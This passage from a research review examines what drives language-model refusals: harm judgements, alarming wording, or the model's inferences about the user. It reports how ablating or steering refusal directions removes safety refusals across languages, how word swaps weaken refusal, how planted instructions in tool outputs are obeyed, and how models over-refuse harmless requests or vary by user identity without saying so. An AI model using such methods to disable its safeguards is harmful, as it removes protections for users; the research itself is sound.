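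Their solution was to make the word for refusing and the word for "harmful" pull against each other. After each instruction they appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, to which the model had to reply "Certainly" or "No". Normally a model answers "No" for a request to make a cake and "Certainly" for a request to make a bomb. Steering had these effects:

- With the harmfulness direction added, the answer for the cake changed to "Certainly".
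- With the harmfulness direction subtracted, the answer for the bomb changed to "No".
- With the refusal direction added, the answer for the cake generally stayed "No", and the answer for the bomb changed to "No".

The bomb result is the strongest evidence against this view. If the refusal direction represented a judgement of harm, adding it should have made the model surer that a bomb is harmful. Instead, the model gave the answer that sounds like a refusal, even though in this setting that answer means the request is safe. The test doesn't show whether the direction represents declining to answer or only the words models use to decline, but in either case it is not a judgement of harm.

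Later work supports the separation between harmfulness and refusal more strongly than it supports the steering result. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found the two nearly at right angles (cosine 0.16) in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI reasoning model. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) also reports that they are partly distinct over longer conversations. When Reblitz-Richardson repeated the reply test, steering along the harm direction reversed 33% of the answers in a Qwen2.5 model. In Llama 3.1 8B it reversed 23% at first, but none in a stricter version that used random directions of the same size for comparison. The causal claim is therefore secure for some models but doubtful for at least one.

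These findings are the best evidence for the harm view, but they also show its limits. Models compute something like harmfulness before they reply, and raising it produces refusal. Yet models also refuse some harmless instructions that their activations group with other harmless ones. Something other than the judgement of harm must cause those refusals, and alarming words are an obvious candidate. The harm view could explain most correct refusals while the vocabulary view explains many of the over-refusals.

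Further training also shows that the connection is loose. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, the models' behaviour changed but their internal representation of harm hardly did. *HARC* (2026) treats the loose connection as a defect and describes a training method that links the two directions.

### How much of refusal the harm signal explains

Although a harm signal can produce refusal, ordinary refusals may depend on it a lot or only a little. Reblitz-Richardson tested this most directly, in OLMo-3-7B, using 42 matched pairs of requests that call for opposite moral judgements. The experiment copied part of the model's activations from its run on one request into its run on the other, then measured what fraction of the effect of copying all the activations this reproduced.

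Copying the harm direction alone reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal. Reblitz-Richardson then copied more and more of the model's moral representation, a set of directions computed from neutral texts and texts with moral content. Copying up to 16 of these directions reproduced at most 27% of the effect on refusal, but 66% of the effect on the model's moral judgements. OLMo-3 apparently has a broad moral understanding that has little effect on its refusals, which depend more on a narrower signal of harm.

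A third of the effect is a lot for one direction among thousands, but the source of most of the effect is still unidentified. The gap between refusal and moral judgement is also uncertain, because there are only 42 pairs and the confidence interval for one measure of the gap includes zero. OLMo-3 is an odd model to use for generalising about refusal, because it refused only about 17% of the requests with the most harmful intent.

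Other models gave different results. In Llama 3.1 8B, the moral representation reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and the harm direction alone reproduced 59%, so the model's refusals seem to draw on moral content beyond harm. Removing the refusal direction lowered Llama's accuracy on moral judgements from 75% to 60%, whereas OLMo-3's accuracy barely changed. Qwen2.5-7B's results fell in between, but there were too few pairs to draw a firm conclusion.

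GPT-OSS writes out its reasoning before it answers, which allowed a different kind of test. When Reblitz-Richardson inserted an analysis critical of a harmless request at the start of that reasoning, the model refused in all seven cases. Inserting an analysis that excused a harmful request turned refusal into compliance in six cases out of ten. The requests themselves did not change, so their vocabulary cannot explain the different responses. However, the model may have reacted to words in the inserted analyses, since an analysis critical of a request probably contains alarming words.

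OLMo-3's checkpoints also show that its moral representation was almost fully formed by the end of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The refusal direction was mostly new after chat and safety training, with a cosine of only 0.155 to its nearest precursor. This fits the harm view's initial argument from learning, that the model had learned a good deal about right and wrong before developers trained it to refuse, and that the later training attached refusal to part of what it had learned.

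### Harm features that act on refusal features

A single direction is a coarse summary, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can show in more detail what contributes to it. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) studied Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. At each layer, they took the ten SAE features most closely aligned with the refusal direction. They then estimated how strongly each feature pushed the start of the reply towards a refusal and kept the 20 most influential.

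Yeo and colleagues repeated the search for seven categories of harmful question. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama turned up in every category, while others were specific to particular categories. Turning down the shared features undid refusal much more effectively than turning down the category-specific ones, even on questions from the category those came from. They concluded that the shared features carry out the refusal, and that the category-specific ones probably represent kinds of harm, such as violence or drugs, and act earlier in the process that leads to refusal.

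To test whether harm features affect refusal features, the researchers turned down the harm features and measured the refusal features. The table gives the average over the seven categories, with random features for comparison. The last two columns show how much the probability that the reply opens with "I" fell.

| Model | Suppression of refusal features, harm features turned down | Same, random features | Fall in probability of "I", harm features turned down | Same, random features |
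|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

This is the clearest evidence of a causal chain from harm to refusal inside a model. Zhao and colleagues' results fit it well. They found that harmfulness directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do, which suggests that many separate detectors of harm trigger one common response.

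The weak point of this view is the label "harm". In the example that Yeo and colleagues use to explain the chain, a harm feature is active on the token "bomb" in a request for a bomb-making tutorial. It would be active there whether it responds to the word "bomb" everywhere or only when somebody wants to build one. To find out which, researchers would have to check whether the feature is inactive when the word is harmless, as in a question about bath bombs. Without that check, the chain is compatible with a vocabulary view in which the first link is a set of word detectors.

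Turning features down can also miss some that contribute to refusal. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) searched the same two models for small sets of features whose removal reverses a refusal, and found some features that become active only after others are suppressed. If removing a feature changes nothing, another may have taken over, so it is harder to prove that a model does not use particular information when it refuses.

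### Refusals that have nothing to do with harm

Models also decline harmless requests. They may say that a question is incomplete, that they cannot perform a task, or that they have no body and so no favourite food. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared such replies with safety refusals. They sorted prompts into 11 groups, including hate speech, help with crime, unanswerable questions and over-refusals, and computed a refusal direction for each by the usual subtraction.

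In Gemma 2 9B the directions were clearly different. Most pairs had a cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few were almost at right angles. The safety directions were more similar to one another than to the directions for incomplete questions or missing abilities. Yet when Joad and colleagues steered three models along each direction, the models behaved much the same every time, refusing more harmful prompts and more benign ones. The directions mainly changed the style of the refusal, from citing a policy to asking for more context.

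To find out why, they looked for SAE features that were active much more often on harmful prompts the model refused than on benign prompts it answered. A shared set of these features recurred across the different kinds of refusal, while many others were specific to a style or subject. Steering along any of the directions presumably activates the shared set.

Removing a direction was more selective than adding one. Removing the safety direction sharply reduced safety refusals and cut over-refusal almost to zero, but the models still declined about 30% to 50% of the prompts in the groups unrelated to safety. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues had already reported several refusal directions that work independently of one another in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025).

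Judging a request harmful is therefore one of several ways a model can come to refuse, and forming a worrying picture of the user could be another. The common core can't be used to tell which one led to a refusal, because Joad and colleagues measured it at the token just before the reply, when the model is already committed to a response. They say that separating features driven by the request from features that prepare the answer would require measuring at earlier positions.

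### The same direction in fourteen languages

Translation changes the words of a request but not its harm, so it is a natural test of the vocabulary view. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Korean, Thai and Yoruba. They computed a refusal direction from the English prompts, removed it, and tested the models on 572 harmful prompts in each language.

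Removing the English direction greatly increased compliance in every language and every model tested. Directions computed from German, Chinese and Thai prompts each worked about as well as the English one. Compliance approached or passed 90% in every language where the models normally refuse reliably. The directions from different languages were nearly parallel.

A list of alarming English words can't produce this result. The Thai word for "bomb" shares no letters with the English one, so learning to react to the English spelling wouldn't lead a model to refuse a Thai request, let alone through the same internal direction. The vocabulary view would require a separate list for each language, all connected to one response.

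Zhao and colleagues found that the refusal direction lies near the output, so its transfer across languages shows that they share the response but is weaker evidence that they share the trigger. Other evidence suggests that models represent a word and its translation similarly. A model could therefore react to the *concept* of a bomb in any language without assessing what the user is asking about bombs. The transfer rules out a trigger tied to spelling, but not a shallow association with alarming ideas, which would survive translation as easily as a real judgement of harm.

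Refusal rates also vary by language. Before any intervention, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of the harmful prompts in English, 3.5% in German and 82.9% in Yoruba. Wang, Wang and colleagues found that the models often separated harmful from harmless prompts less clearly outside English, and they attribute the weaker refusals to this. The harm view predicts this pattern, since a model that cannot recognise harm has no reason to refuse. But the pattern also fits the view that alarming words trigger refusal, since a model with a poor grasp of Yoruba would fail to recognise those words too.

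### Whether the harm direction carries harm or wording

All the directions described so far come from comparing sets of prompts, and the sets differ in more than harm. Arditi and colleagues' harmful prompts include requests for a phishing scam, a computer virus and a way to break into a building. The harmless ones ask for a Memorial Day speech and the benefits of going to college. A direction that separates these sets might capture harm, crime as a subject, a few dozen conspicuous words, or the fact that one set is mostly requests for instructions.

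Wang, Wei and colleagues trained probes on seven models to separate malicious prompts from benign ones. The probes scored above 98% on new prompts from the same collections, but many scored far lower on other collections. One probe on Llama 3.1 70B flagged only 0.4% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases usually scored above 95% on the original collections, so a probe's high score there is poor evidence that it detects anything beyond wording.

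They next had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the prompts but keep their form, so that a request to make a bomb became a request to make bread. The probes still classified 63% to 92% of these harmless versions as malicious. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions in a different form, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. The probes also classified 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe questions, which do contain alarming words, as malicious.

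Wang, Wei and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned phrasing and trigger words. The bread result mostly shows the effect of phrasing, because the probes kept flagging requests after the alarming words were removed. It supports neither the harm view nor the view that alarming words trigger refusal.

A probe may rely on different cues from the model, so a bad probe does not imply that the model fails to understand harm. The three models that gave bad probes labelled the prompts almost perfectly when asked. However, they were labelling the original prompts, in which alarming words alone would often have given the right answer. Asking the models about the bread versions would have been a better test.

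Steering alone cannot show whether a direction represents harm or alarming words. Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction changed the models' answers about harm, which a probe cannot do, but a direction that represented alarming words might also make a model call a cake recipe harmful. Zhang and colleagues controlled refusal with a direction built from pairs of matched words, so causing refusal does not prove that a direction represents harm.

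Refused harmless prompts in Zhao and colleagues' clusters answer the objection better. Such prompts usually look dangerous. If the activations at the end of the instruction recorded only alarming words, these prompts should have clustered with the harmful ones, but they clustered with the harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues also used the clusters to detect harmful requests rewritten in persuasive language, which changes the wording a great deal. On Qwen2 this caught 75% of them, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model that Meta trained to detect unsafe content. The method still missed a quarter, so the reading of harm depends partly on wording, but rewording weakened it far less than a change of collection weakened the probes.

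*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* supports this view more directly because it varied harm and wording separately. Its harm probe gave almost the same score to harmful prompts with and without alarming words.

None of these experiments varied the person asking. Their harmful prompts are mostly bare instructions for acts such as fraud, hacking and violence, which would be harmful whoever sent them, and their harmless prompts are safe for nearly everyone. A direction computed from these prompts doesn't show whether the harm signal for the fasting question would rise after the user disclosed an eating disorder.

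## The view that the model judges the person asking

To test whether refusal depends on who is asking, researchers have to change the model's picture of its user while keeping the request the same. Ghandeharioun and colleagues did this in 2024 with Llama 2 13B. The model refused all the harmful requests they took from AdvBench, so they had another model reword them to sound less blatant. Llama 2 answered 39% of the 100 reworded requests set aside for testing.

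They then made a steering vector for each of several kinds of user. For the selfish user, they collected about 100 statements that such a person might make and turned each into a yes-or-no question that users ask about themselves. The vector is the average difference between the model's activations when the answer is "yes" and when it is "no". In a separate check, adding a vector generally made the model more likely to agree that the user had the trait, and subtracting it made the model less likely to.

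The table shows the share of harmful requests that the model answered when they steered it at layer 13 of 40.

| Trait of the user | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| selfish | 23% | 53% |
| unlawful | 32% | 48% |
| close-minded | 31% | 48% |
| altruistic | 38% | 38% |
| law-abiding | 38% | 34% |
| prefers coffee to tea | 45% | 40% |

The selfish vector had the largest effect. The rewording had accidentally made about a tenth of the requests harmless. Steering had much less effect on these, so steering did not simply make the model more or less willing to answer requests in general.

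Adding the coffee-drinker vector, which served as a control, raised the share of requests answered by six points, so the small changes for altruistic and law-abiding users are weak evidence of an effect. The evidence is good only for an effect of suspicion, since Llama 2 answered less often when the user seemed selfish and more often when the researchers removed that impression. Even this result may not hold for other models. In a preliminary repeat on Google's Gemma 7B, the model answered 78% of requests with the coffee vector added and 58% with it subtracted, a larger gap than most personality traits produced.

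Ghandeharioun and colleagues also examined how the model interpreted requests. They inserted activations from a steered request into a new prompt about the user's motives and let the model complete it. When they had subtracted the selfish vector, the completions gave innocent explanations. One described a request for misinformation about a current event as a fictional study meant to make readers think critically. This suggests that the model may interpret an ambiguous request according to who seems to be asking, then refuse or comply based on that interpretation.

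It is less clear that the vectors represent the user. The selfish vector had a cosine of 0.88 with a refusal vector the researchers built the same way, and the power-seeking vector had a cosine of 0.76. The method accounts for part of this overlap, because vectors made from "yes" answers resembled one another whatever they were about. Subtracting the refusal vector raised the share of answers to 42%, while subtracting the selfish vector raised it to 53%. The selfish vector therefore does something the refusal vector does not, though the two may have much in common.

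### A user vector that researchers can read and rewrite

A list of statements about selfishness reflects the researchers' idea of a selfish user, which may differ from the model's. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) worked from what models infer in natural conversation. They found that probes trained on stated traits often miss these inferences. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B, using about 27,000 real conversations and 31,000 adversarial prompts.

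This method treats a model's answer to a multiple-choice question about the user as its belief. The questions cover 13 attributes. Five are demographic: gender, continent, education, political orientation and income. The other eight are trust in AI, tolerance of AI errors, interaction style, intent, complexity of reasoning, truth-seeking, emotional state and preferred kind of evidence. One version of the intent question offers the options "good-faith" and "abusive". The researchers ask each question in at least four layouts, with the options in different positions, and average the probabilities the model gives each option.

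They then compress these beliefs, using two copies of the model whose own weights stay fixed. The first copy reads the conversation. A matrix A turns its activation h at the last token, a list of 4,096 numbers, into a user vector v of only 128:

v = A h

The second copy receives a question about the user but never sees the conversation. Another matrix, B, expands v to full size and adds it to this copy's activation g:

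g′ = g + B v

Training adjusts A and B until the second copy gives the answers that the model gave after reading the conversation. Since the second copy has no other information about the conversation, the 128 numbers have to carry whatever it needs. The training measures the remaining error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match:

D = Σ b log(b / b̂)

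Here b is the probability the model assigns to an option after reading the conversation, b̂ is the probability the second copy assigns to the same option, and the sum runs over the options. Suppose the model assigns 0.9 to "adversarial" and 0.1 to "benign". If the second copy assigns 0.5 to each, D is 0.37. If it assigns 0.8 and 0.2, D falls to 0.04.

Holmov and colleagues trained linear probes on the user vector. These recovered the model's beliefs almost as well as probes on the full activation, scoring 0.67 against 0.70 in Llama on a measure where 1 is perfect. To change a belief, they averaged the vectors of users with one value of an attribute, subtracted the average for users with another value, and injected the difference through B. In Llama, this changed the model's answer about the user in 78% of cases. A direction computed from the full activations changed it in 21%, and a random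 direction in 13%. The advantage was smaller in Qwen3 (51%, 38% and 27%) and OLMo-3 (44%, 21% and 15%).

The user vector is better evidence of a user model than an ordinary probe is, because writing it back changes the model's answers. However, the edits were not very precise. In Llama, changing one attribute also changed the answers about the other 12 attributes 37% of the time, so an edit meant to change only the user's intent is likely to change how the model represents the user's other attributes.

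### Inferred intent and refusal

Four of the attributes had nearly the same direction in all three models, with a mean cosine of 0.91: adversarial to benign intent, skeptical to trusting, low to high tolerance of errors, and hostile to conversational style. Holmov and colleagues suggest that the models classify users along this one axis and adjust their safety behaviour accordingly.

The training data may explain part of the overlap. Just over half of it is adversarial prompts, and the rest is ordinary conversation. If users in the ordinary conversations seem friendlier, more trusting and more tolerant, all four directions will partly reflect the difference between the two kinds of data.

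The researchers used each prompt's position along the intent direction, a single number, to predict whether Llama 3.1 8B would refuse it. On 390 prompts from a set of forbidden questions, this gave an AUC of 0.94, which means the number correctly ranks a random pair of one refused and one answered prompt 94% of the time. A simple cut-off classified 88% of the prompts correctly.

They then tested whether changing the intent Llama inferred would change whether it refused. They gave Llama harmful requests from StrongREJECT, another public collection, and shifted the user vector from adversarial towards benign without changing the text. The table also shows how specific the replies were, on a scale from 1 to 5.

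| Edit to the user vector | Refusal rate | Specificity of replies |
|---|---|---|
| none | 98% | 1.86 |
| intent, adversarial to benign | 62% | 3.30 |
| gender, female to male | 87% | 2.06 |
| random direction (average of three) | 87% | 2.66 |

The strongest single result for the user-model view comes from Holmov and colleagues. Refusal fell by 36 points when they edited the model's inference about the user's intent, but by only 11 when they edited inferred gender or made random edits of the same size. About 25 points of the fall therefore seem to depend on the content of the edit. The model still refused most of the requests, so inferred intent was at most one influence among several. They ran the refusal experiments on one small model and did not report whether making a user seem adversarial causes it to refuse harmless requests.

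### Whether inferred intent is a judgement of harm

The main difficulty with this view is that the model could infer intent only from the request. Someone who asks for help with fraud probably means harm, but the model can infer this only because it recognises that fraud is harmful. A score for intent would then predict refusal for the same reason that a score for harm does, so the AUC of 0.94 fits the harm view just as well.

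The causal result has the same weakness. The text of the request stayed fixed, but the model's judgement of it may have changed. Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction also changed refusal without any change to the text, and moving a user from adversarial to benign may largely amount to reversing that direction. Researchers could test this by measuring the cosine between the two directions, or by editing intent while holding the harmfulness component constant. Holmov and colleagues did not compare the intent direction with a harm direction or a refusal direction in the main paper or its appendices. Their two controls rule out a general effect of disturbing the activations, but not the possibility that the intent direction represents the model's judgement of harm.

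A defender of the user-model view needs a direction derived from differences between users, or between attitudes to users, when the request is harmless. In *TrustMI*, Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026) came close to this. They used Claude Opus 5 to write 2,000 everyday conversations in which the user makes a claim that the assistant cannot check, such as holding a qualification or having completed a step. Each conversation has two possible replies, one that relies on the claim and one that helps without relying on it, and neither is a refusal.

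They learned a steering vector for each layer from these pairs. Adding the vectors makes the trusting reply more likely, and subtracting them makes the distrustful reply more likely. They applied the vectors to the user's message, before the model wrote anything, so the vectors could affect the reply only by changing how the model processed the message. Because the conversations contained no refusals and both replies completed the same task, the vectors are unlikely to encode the difference between harmful and harmless requests.

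Lasnier and colleagues tested six models on AgentHarm, a set of harmful multi-step tasks. Lowering trust reduced harmful behaviour in all six. In Llama 3.1 70B, the harmful behaviour score fell from 25.5% to 11.2% at the strongest setting. In most of the models, raising trust increased harmful behaviour and reduced refusals. The trust vectors were nearly at right angles to refusal directions from earlier work, and steering along those refusal directions did not reproduce the effects. Trust is therefore probably distinct from refusal, which Holmov and colleagues could not establish for their intent axis.

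But the same vectors govern how far a model relies on any text it receives, so the user may be just one source among others rather than a person the model pictures. The researchers also added the vectors to tool outputs, such as text an agent retrieves from websites or bank records. Lowering trust in these outputs made the agents much less likely to obey malicious instructions hidden in them. This protection disappeared when the researchers steered only the user's messages. Strong distrust also made the agents worse at harmless tasks, so general caution may explain some of the reduction in harm at that setting.

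*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering towards traits with no obvious bearing on safety can change how often models comply with harmful requests. The paper suggests that the vectors' geometry causes this, not their meaning. This is another reason not to infer a vector's meaning from its effect on refusal.

The model's picture of the user should also be distinguished from the character the model adopts for itself. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) found that this character affects whether the reply expresses refusal. Making a model more compliant and making its user seem more trustworthy could both lower refusal, but only the second would show that the model was judging the person.

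### How current models treat users they recognise

Most of the steering experiments used small models or models several generations old, but more capable models also represent their users. A method described on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability publication, translates the activations of Claude models into text, and the resulting descriptions include user traits such as gender. Evidence about how such information affects refusal in the newest models comes mainly from their behaviour.

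Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed behavioural test, described in *User awareness in frontier models*. They tested Claude Sonnet 5 inside Claude Code, a programming tool that puts the user's email address into the model's context. They invented or looked up details for 280 users in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, unknown people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary members of the public. They then sent the same 100 borderline requests from OR-Bench-Hard under each user's identity. A second model, which did not see the identity, recorded whether Claude refused, whether it gave substantive help, and whether it questioned the user's motives.

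On average, Claude refused well-known AI figures about as often as it refused ordinary users, but the rest of its behaviour varied from person to person. When the user was Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude was suspicious 7.3 percentage points less often than with ordinary users and gave substantive help 8.1 points more often. When the user was the linguist Emily Bender, Claude was suspicious 14 points more often and gave substantive help 13 points less often. Zhong and colleagues stress that these differences reflect associations in the model and are not evidence about the people themselves.

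The requests were identical, so only the information about the user can explain the differences. Identity affected how suspicious and helpful Claude was, but it did not lower the average rate of outright refusal for the well-known AI group. Counting unhelpful, suspicious answers as partial refusals might lead to the conclusion that identity matters a great deal. When the researchers repeated the test on GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, they found no significant differences in suspicion between individual users.

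Claude hardly ever mentioned the user's identity as a reason. Across the main experiments, which also covered tasks such as grading answers, a judge found explicit reasoning about the user in 118 of 14,066 trials, or 0.84%. The true figure could be higher, because the judge had only summaries of Sonnet's reasoning. But when the researchers turned reasoning off for another task, in which Claude predicted its own behaviour, the effects of identity largely remained.

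In a comparison of 24 models, older models mentioned the user in their reasoning far more often than newer ones. GLM-4.6 did so in 64% of its reasoning traces and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%, compared with less than 3% for the latest Claude and GPT models. The newer models' behaviour still changed depending on the user, so a reasoning trace that does not mention the user is poor evidence that the user made no difference to the reply.

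### Hostile intent and vulnerability as separate causes

The experiments so far concern whether the model trusts the user. None tests whether a model refuses because it infers that the user is unwell, in distress or young. Ghandeharioun and colleagues' personas covered religion, ethnicity, gender, politics and character, but not age, illness or distress. Holmov and colleagues included the user's emotional state (neutral, stressed, frustrated, angry, sad or excited). They showed that they could edit the model's belief about that state, but in the refusal experiment they edited only its beliefs about intent and gender.

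No published experiment appears to have changed a model's internal representation of its user as distressed, ill or young and measured the effect on refusal. The causal evidence for the user-model view therefore concerns suspected hostility, and it cannot be applied to suspected vulnerability, which calls for a different reply.

The two beliefs also rest on different evidence. A harmful request is itself a sign of hostile intent, which is why intent and harm are hard to separate. The fasting question contains no sign of an eating disorder. If researchers could make a model believe that the person asking had one, and the reply changed, they could not attribute the change to a judgement of harm based on the request alone. A causal test of vulnerability might therefore be easier to interpret than the existing tests of intent.

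The tools for such a test seem to be available. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained decoders that extract a model's beliefs about its user from activations, including the belief that a user is paranoid. The decoders also predicted how the model would behave after targeted edits to its internal workings. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* examines how models infer a user's age category and whether steering can strengthen or suppress that inference.

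The closest experiment on youth changed a word in the request, not the model's belief about the user's age. In *Beyond Prompt Heuristics*, Misra, Okite and Mihalcea (2026) told six models that the user was a teenager and asked for film and television recommendations. Qwen3.5-27B gave unsuitable recommendations in reply to 80% of these ordinary requests, but gave no unsuitable replies to requests about drugs, alcohol or sex. When the researchers replaced a harmless adjective with "naughty", the unsuitable share of its recommendations fell from 80% to 23%. Two smaller models, examined more closely, refused much more often after such changes. For Gemini 3 Flash, the unsuitable share rose from 33% to 93%.

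Misra and colleagues then copied the activations at the changed word from one version of a request to the other in two open models. In the early layers, this moved the share of unsuitable replies towards that of the version the activations came from. This shows that the word influenced the reply, but it doesn't show what the model's belief about the user's age contributed. A user who asks for a "naughty" film is also asking for something different from one who asks for a popular film. Since the user was young in every version, we cannot tell how often the models would have refused an adult. The study shows that stating a user's age may not be enough to make a model act on it, and that an alarming word can reduce unsuitable replies.

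A model could also mistake vulnerability for hostility. In Holmov and colleagues' models, a hostile style of interaction lay close to adversarial intent, so someone who writes angrily because they are in distress might look like an attacker. If the model then refused, it would be responding to the person, but misreading them. Nobody seems to have tested this directly. To show how misleading a request can be, a clinician in *Beyond the Single Turn* said that a person trying to obtain methamphetamine might be doing so because a landlord has offered to waive the rent in exchange. She said that in a clinical encounter she would ask what the person was seeking from it, and one user in the study also wanted models to ask what somebody means before refusing.

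## What refusal follows when harm and alarming words are separated

In most test sets, the harmful requests also sound harmful, so either the harm or the wording could cause a refusal. To separate the two, researchers also need harmful requests in plain language and harmless requests that sound alarming. A model that responded only to harm would refuse the plainly worded harmful requests and answer the alarming harmless ones, while a model that responded only to alarming words would do the opposite.

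Alex Kwon ran this comparison for *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* and preregistered it, fixing the word list and labels before looking at any results. The list covered eight categories, including violence, weapons, drugs and fraud. Kwon split prompts from AdvBench by whether they contained a listed word. The alarming but harmless prompts came from the safe part of XSTest, and the plain harmless ones from Alpaca. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight chat model, received 120 prompts of each kind. The last column of the table gives the average score from a probe Kwon trained to detect harm.

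| Prompts | Refused | Harm score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| harmful, alarming words | 100% | 0.98 |
| harmful, plain words | 100% | 0.98 |
| harmless, alarming | 59% | 0.23 |
| harmless, plain | 8% | 0.04 |

The model refused 100% of the harmful requests that were plainly worded and 59% of the harmless requests that sounded alarming. Neither harm nor alarming wording alone can explain both results, but harm had the greater effect when the two conflicted.

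Kwon summarised the results with a logistic regression, which gives each cause a weight:

log-odds of refusal = a + 5.12 × harm + 2.20 × alarming wording

Harm and alarming wording are each coded 1 if present and 0 if absent, and a is a constant. The odds of refusal are the chance of refusal divided by the chance of an answer. With these weights, harm multiplies the odds by about 167 and alarming wording by about 9.

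The weight of 5.12 for harm is less exact than it looks, because Qwen refused all 240 harmful prompts. A larger weight would always fit these data slightly better, so the figure must depend partly on how the fitting procedure limits large weights. The ranking of the two causes is more reliable than the ratio of their weights.

### The ceiling on harmful prompts

If Qwen already refuses 100% of plainly worded harmful prompts, adding alarming words can't raise that rate. So the first two rows of the table show that alarming words aren't necessary for refusal in this model, but the words may still have an influence that these rows can't show.

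Kwon repeated the experiment on SmolLM2-1.7B, a model that refuses less readily, to avoid the ceiling effect. It refused 66% of the harmful prompts with alarming words, 59% of the harmful prompts without them, and only 12% of the harmless prompts that sounded alarming. Harm again had a much larger effect than wording, with regression weights of 2.83 and 0.55 respectively.

Kwon describes the seven-point difference as a real but small effect of words. But with 120 prompts in each group, the standard error of the difference is about six points, so chance alone would produce a gap this large roughly a quarter of the time. The synonym swaps by Zhang and colleagues are better evidence that words affect the refusal of harmful prompts, because they lowered refusal in all eight of their models. The swaps made the replies only slightly more harmful, by at most 0.04 as scored by a separate safety model.

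### What the four groups contain

Both groups of harmful prompts come from AdvBench, so they share a general style. This makes the comparison between them the most reliable part of Kwon's experiment. But the groups contain different requests, not the same requests with and without alarming words, and those in one group may be more serious.

The plain group also contains some alarming wording. One of its prompts is about committing insider trading, which names a crime without using any word on the list. Someone who thinks words trigger refusal could reply that the model was reacting to words Kwon left out. A handmade list is bound to miss some, since Zhang and colleagues found models sensitive to words across a vocabulary of more than 71,000.

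A more serious problem is that "alarming" means different things in the harmful and harmless groups. In the harmful half of the experiment, an alarming prompt contains a listed word. Only 54 of the alarming harmless prompts did, too few to fill the group, so Kwon used XSTest's safe questions whether or not they contained one. In the harmless half, "alarming" therefore means that a prompt sounds harmful in some broader way. XSTest includes questions about discrimination and the privacy of public figures, which a model might refuse without reacting to any particular word.

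XSTest and Alpaca also differ in subject and phrasing, so part of the 51-point gap between the harmless groups may arise only because Qwen refuses questions that resemble XSTest's. Kwon therefore treats the gap as an upper limit on the effect of alarming wording.

*Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) came close to keeping the task the same while varying only how offensive the text was. It gave models the harmless task of rewriting abusive posts in inoffensive language. The models refused some posts, and in almost every model those posts were more toxic than the average post in the same collection. Offensive content can therefore make a model refuse a harmless task. The toxicity scores reflect a post's meaning as well as its vocabulary, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of words either.

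### A conclusion that Kwon withdrew

Kwon first ran the analysis on XSTest alone and reached a different conclusion. One direction in the activations separated XSTest's unsafe prompts from its safe ones, and another separated the prompts the model refused from those it answered. In the later layers, the cosine similarity between the two directions was about 0.1. Kwon took this to mean that refusal depends on some feature other than harm.

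The problem was the choice of prompts. On XSTest, the mismatches between harm and refusal are mostly cases where a model refuses safe questions that sound dangerous, so the refusal direction had partly captured alarming wording. In the experiment with four groups, the refusal direction was closer to the harm direction (a cosine similarity of 0.34 in the middle layers) than to a direction for alarming wording (0.13). Kwon withdrew the earlier claim.

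Zhao and colleagues had also reported a cosine of about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2. Kwon's correction doesn't overturn their finding, because Zhao and colleagues also showed that steering along the two directions has different effects. The two results are compatible, since a model can represent harm and refusal separately and still refuse mainly because it has detected harm.

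However, the cosine between two directions depends on how researchers compute them. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) found a direction for harmful intent in each of 12 models. When the study computed this direction from the last token, and again from the largest values across all tokens, the two results were nearly at right angles, even at the same layer. Removing one left the other almost intact. The angle between "harm" and "refusal" directions, whether small or large, is therefore weak evidence unless steering supports it.

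### What probes for malicious requests learn

Kwon's harm probe gave harmful prompts almost identical scores whether or not they contained listed words, and Kwon concluded that the model's representation of harm does not depend on keywords. That conclusion holds only if the probe measures harm, and *False Sense of Security*, by Wang, Wei and colleagues, gives good reason to doubt that such probes do.

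The probes still classified most prompts as malicious after GPT-4o had replaced the harmful content but kept the grammar and length, so the probes had learned phrasing. Their false alarms on XSTest suggest that they had also learned trigger words.

Wang, Wei and colleagues also trained probes on different layers. Probes on the first layer, where a model has barely begun to process the text, scored 94% to 98% on prompts from the collections they were trained on. On AdvBench, which was new to the probes, first-layer probes detected 23% to 33% of the harmful prompts and last-layer probes detected 34% to 43%. Later layers therefore improve detection somewhat, but a high score on familiar collections requires hardly any understanding of the request.

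Kwon's claim about keywords is weakened because the probe learned from AdvBench, the same source as both groups of harmful prompts. A probe that had learned only AdvBench's phrasing would also give both groups 0.98. Testing a harmless version of each prompt with the same phrasing would have shown whether the probe detected anything more.

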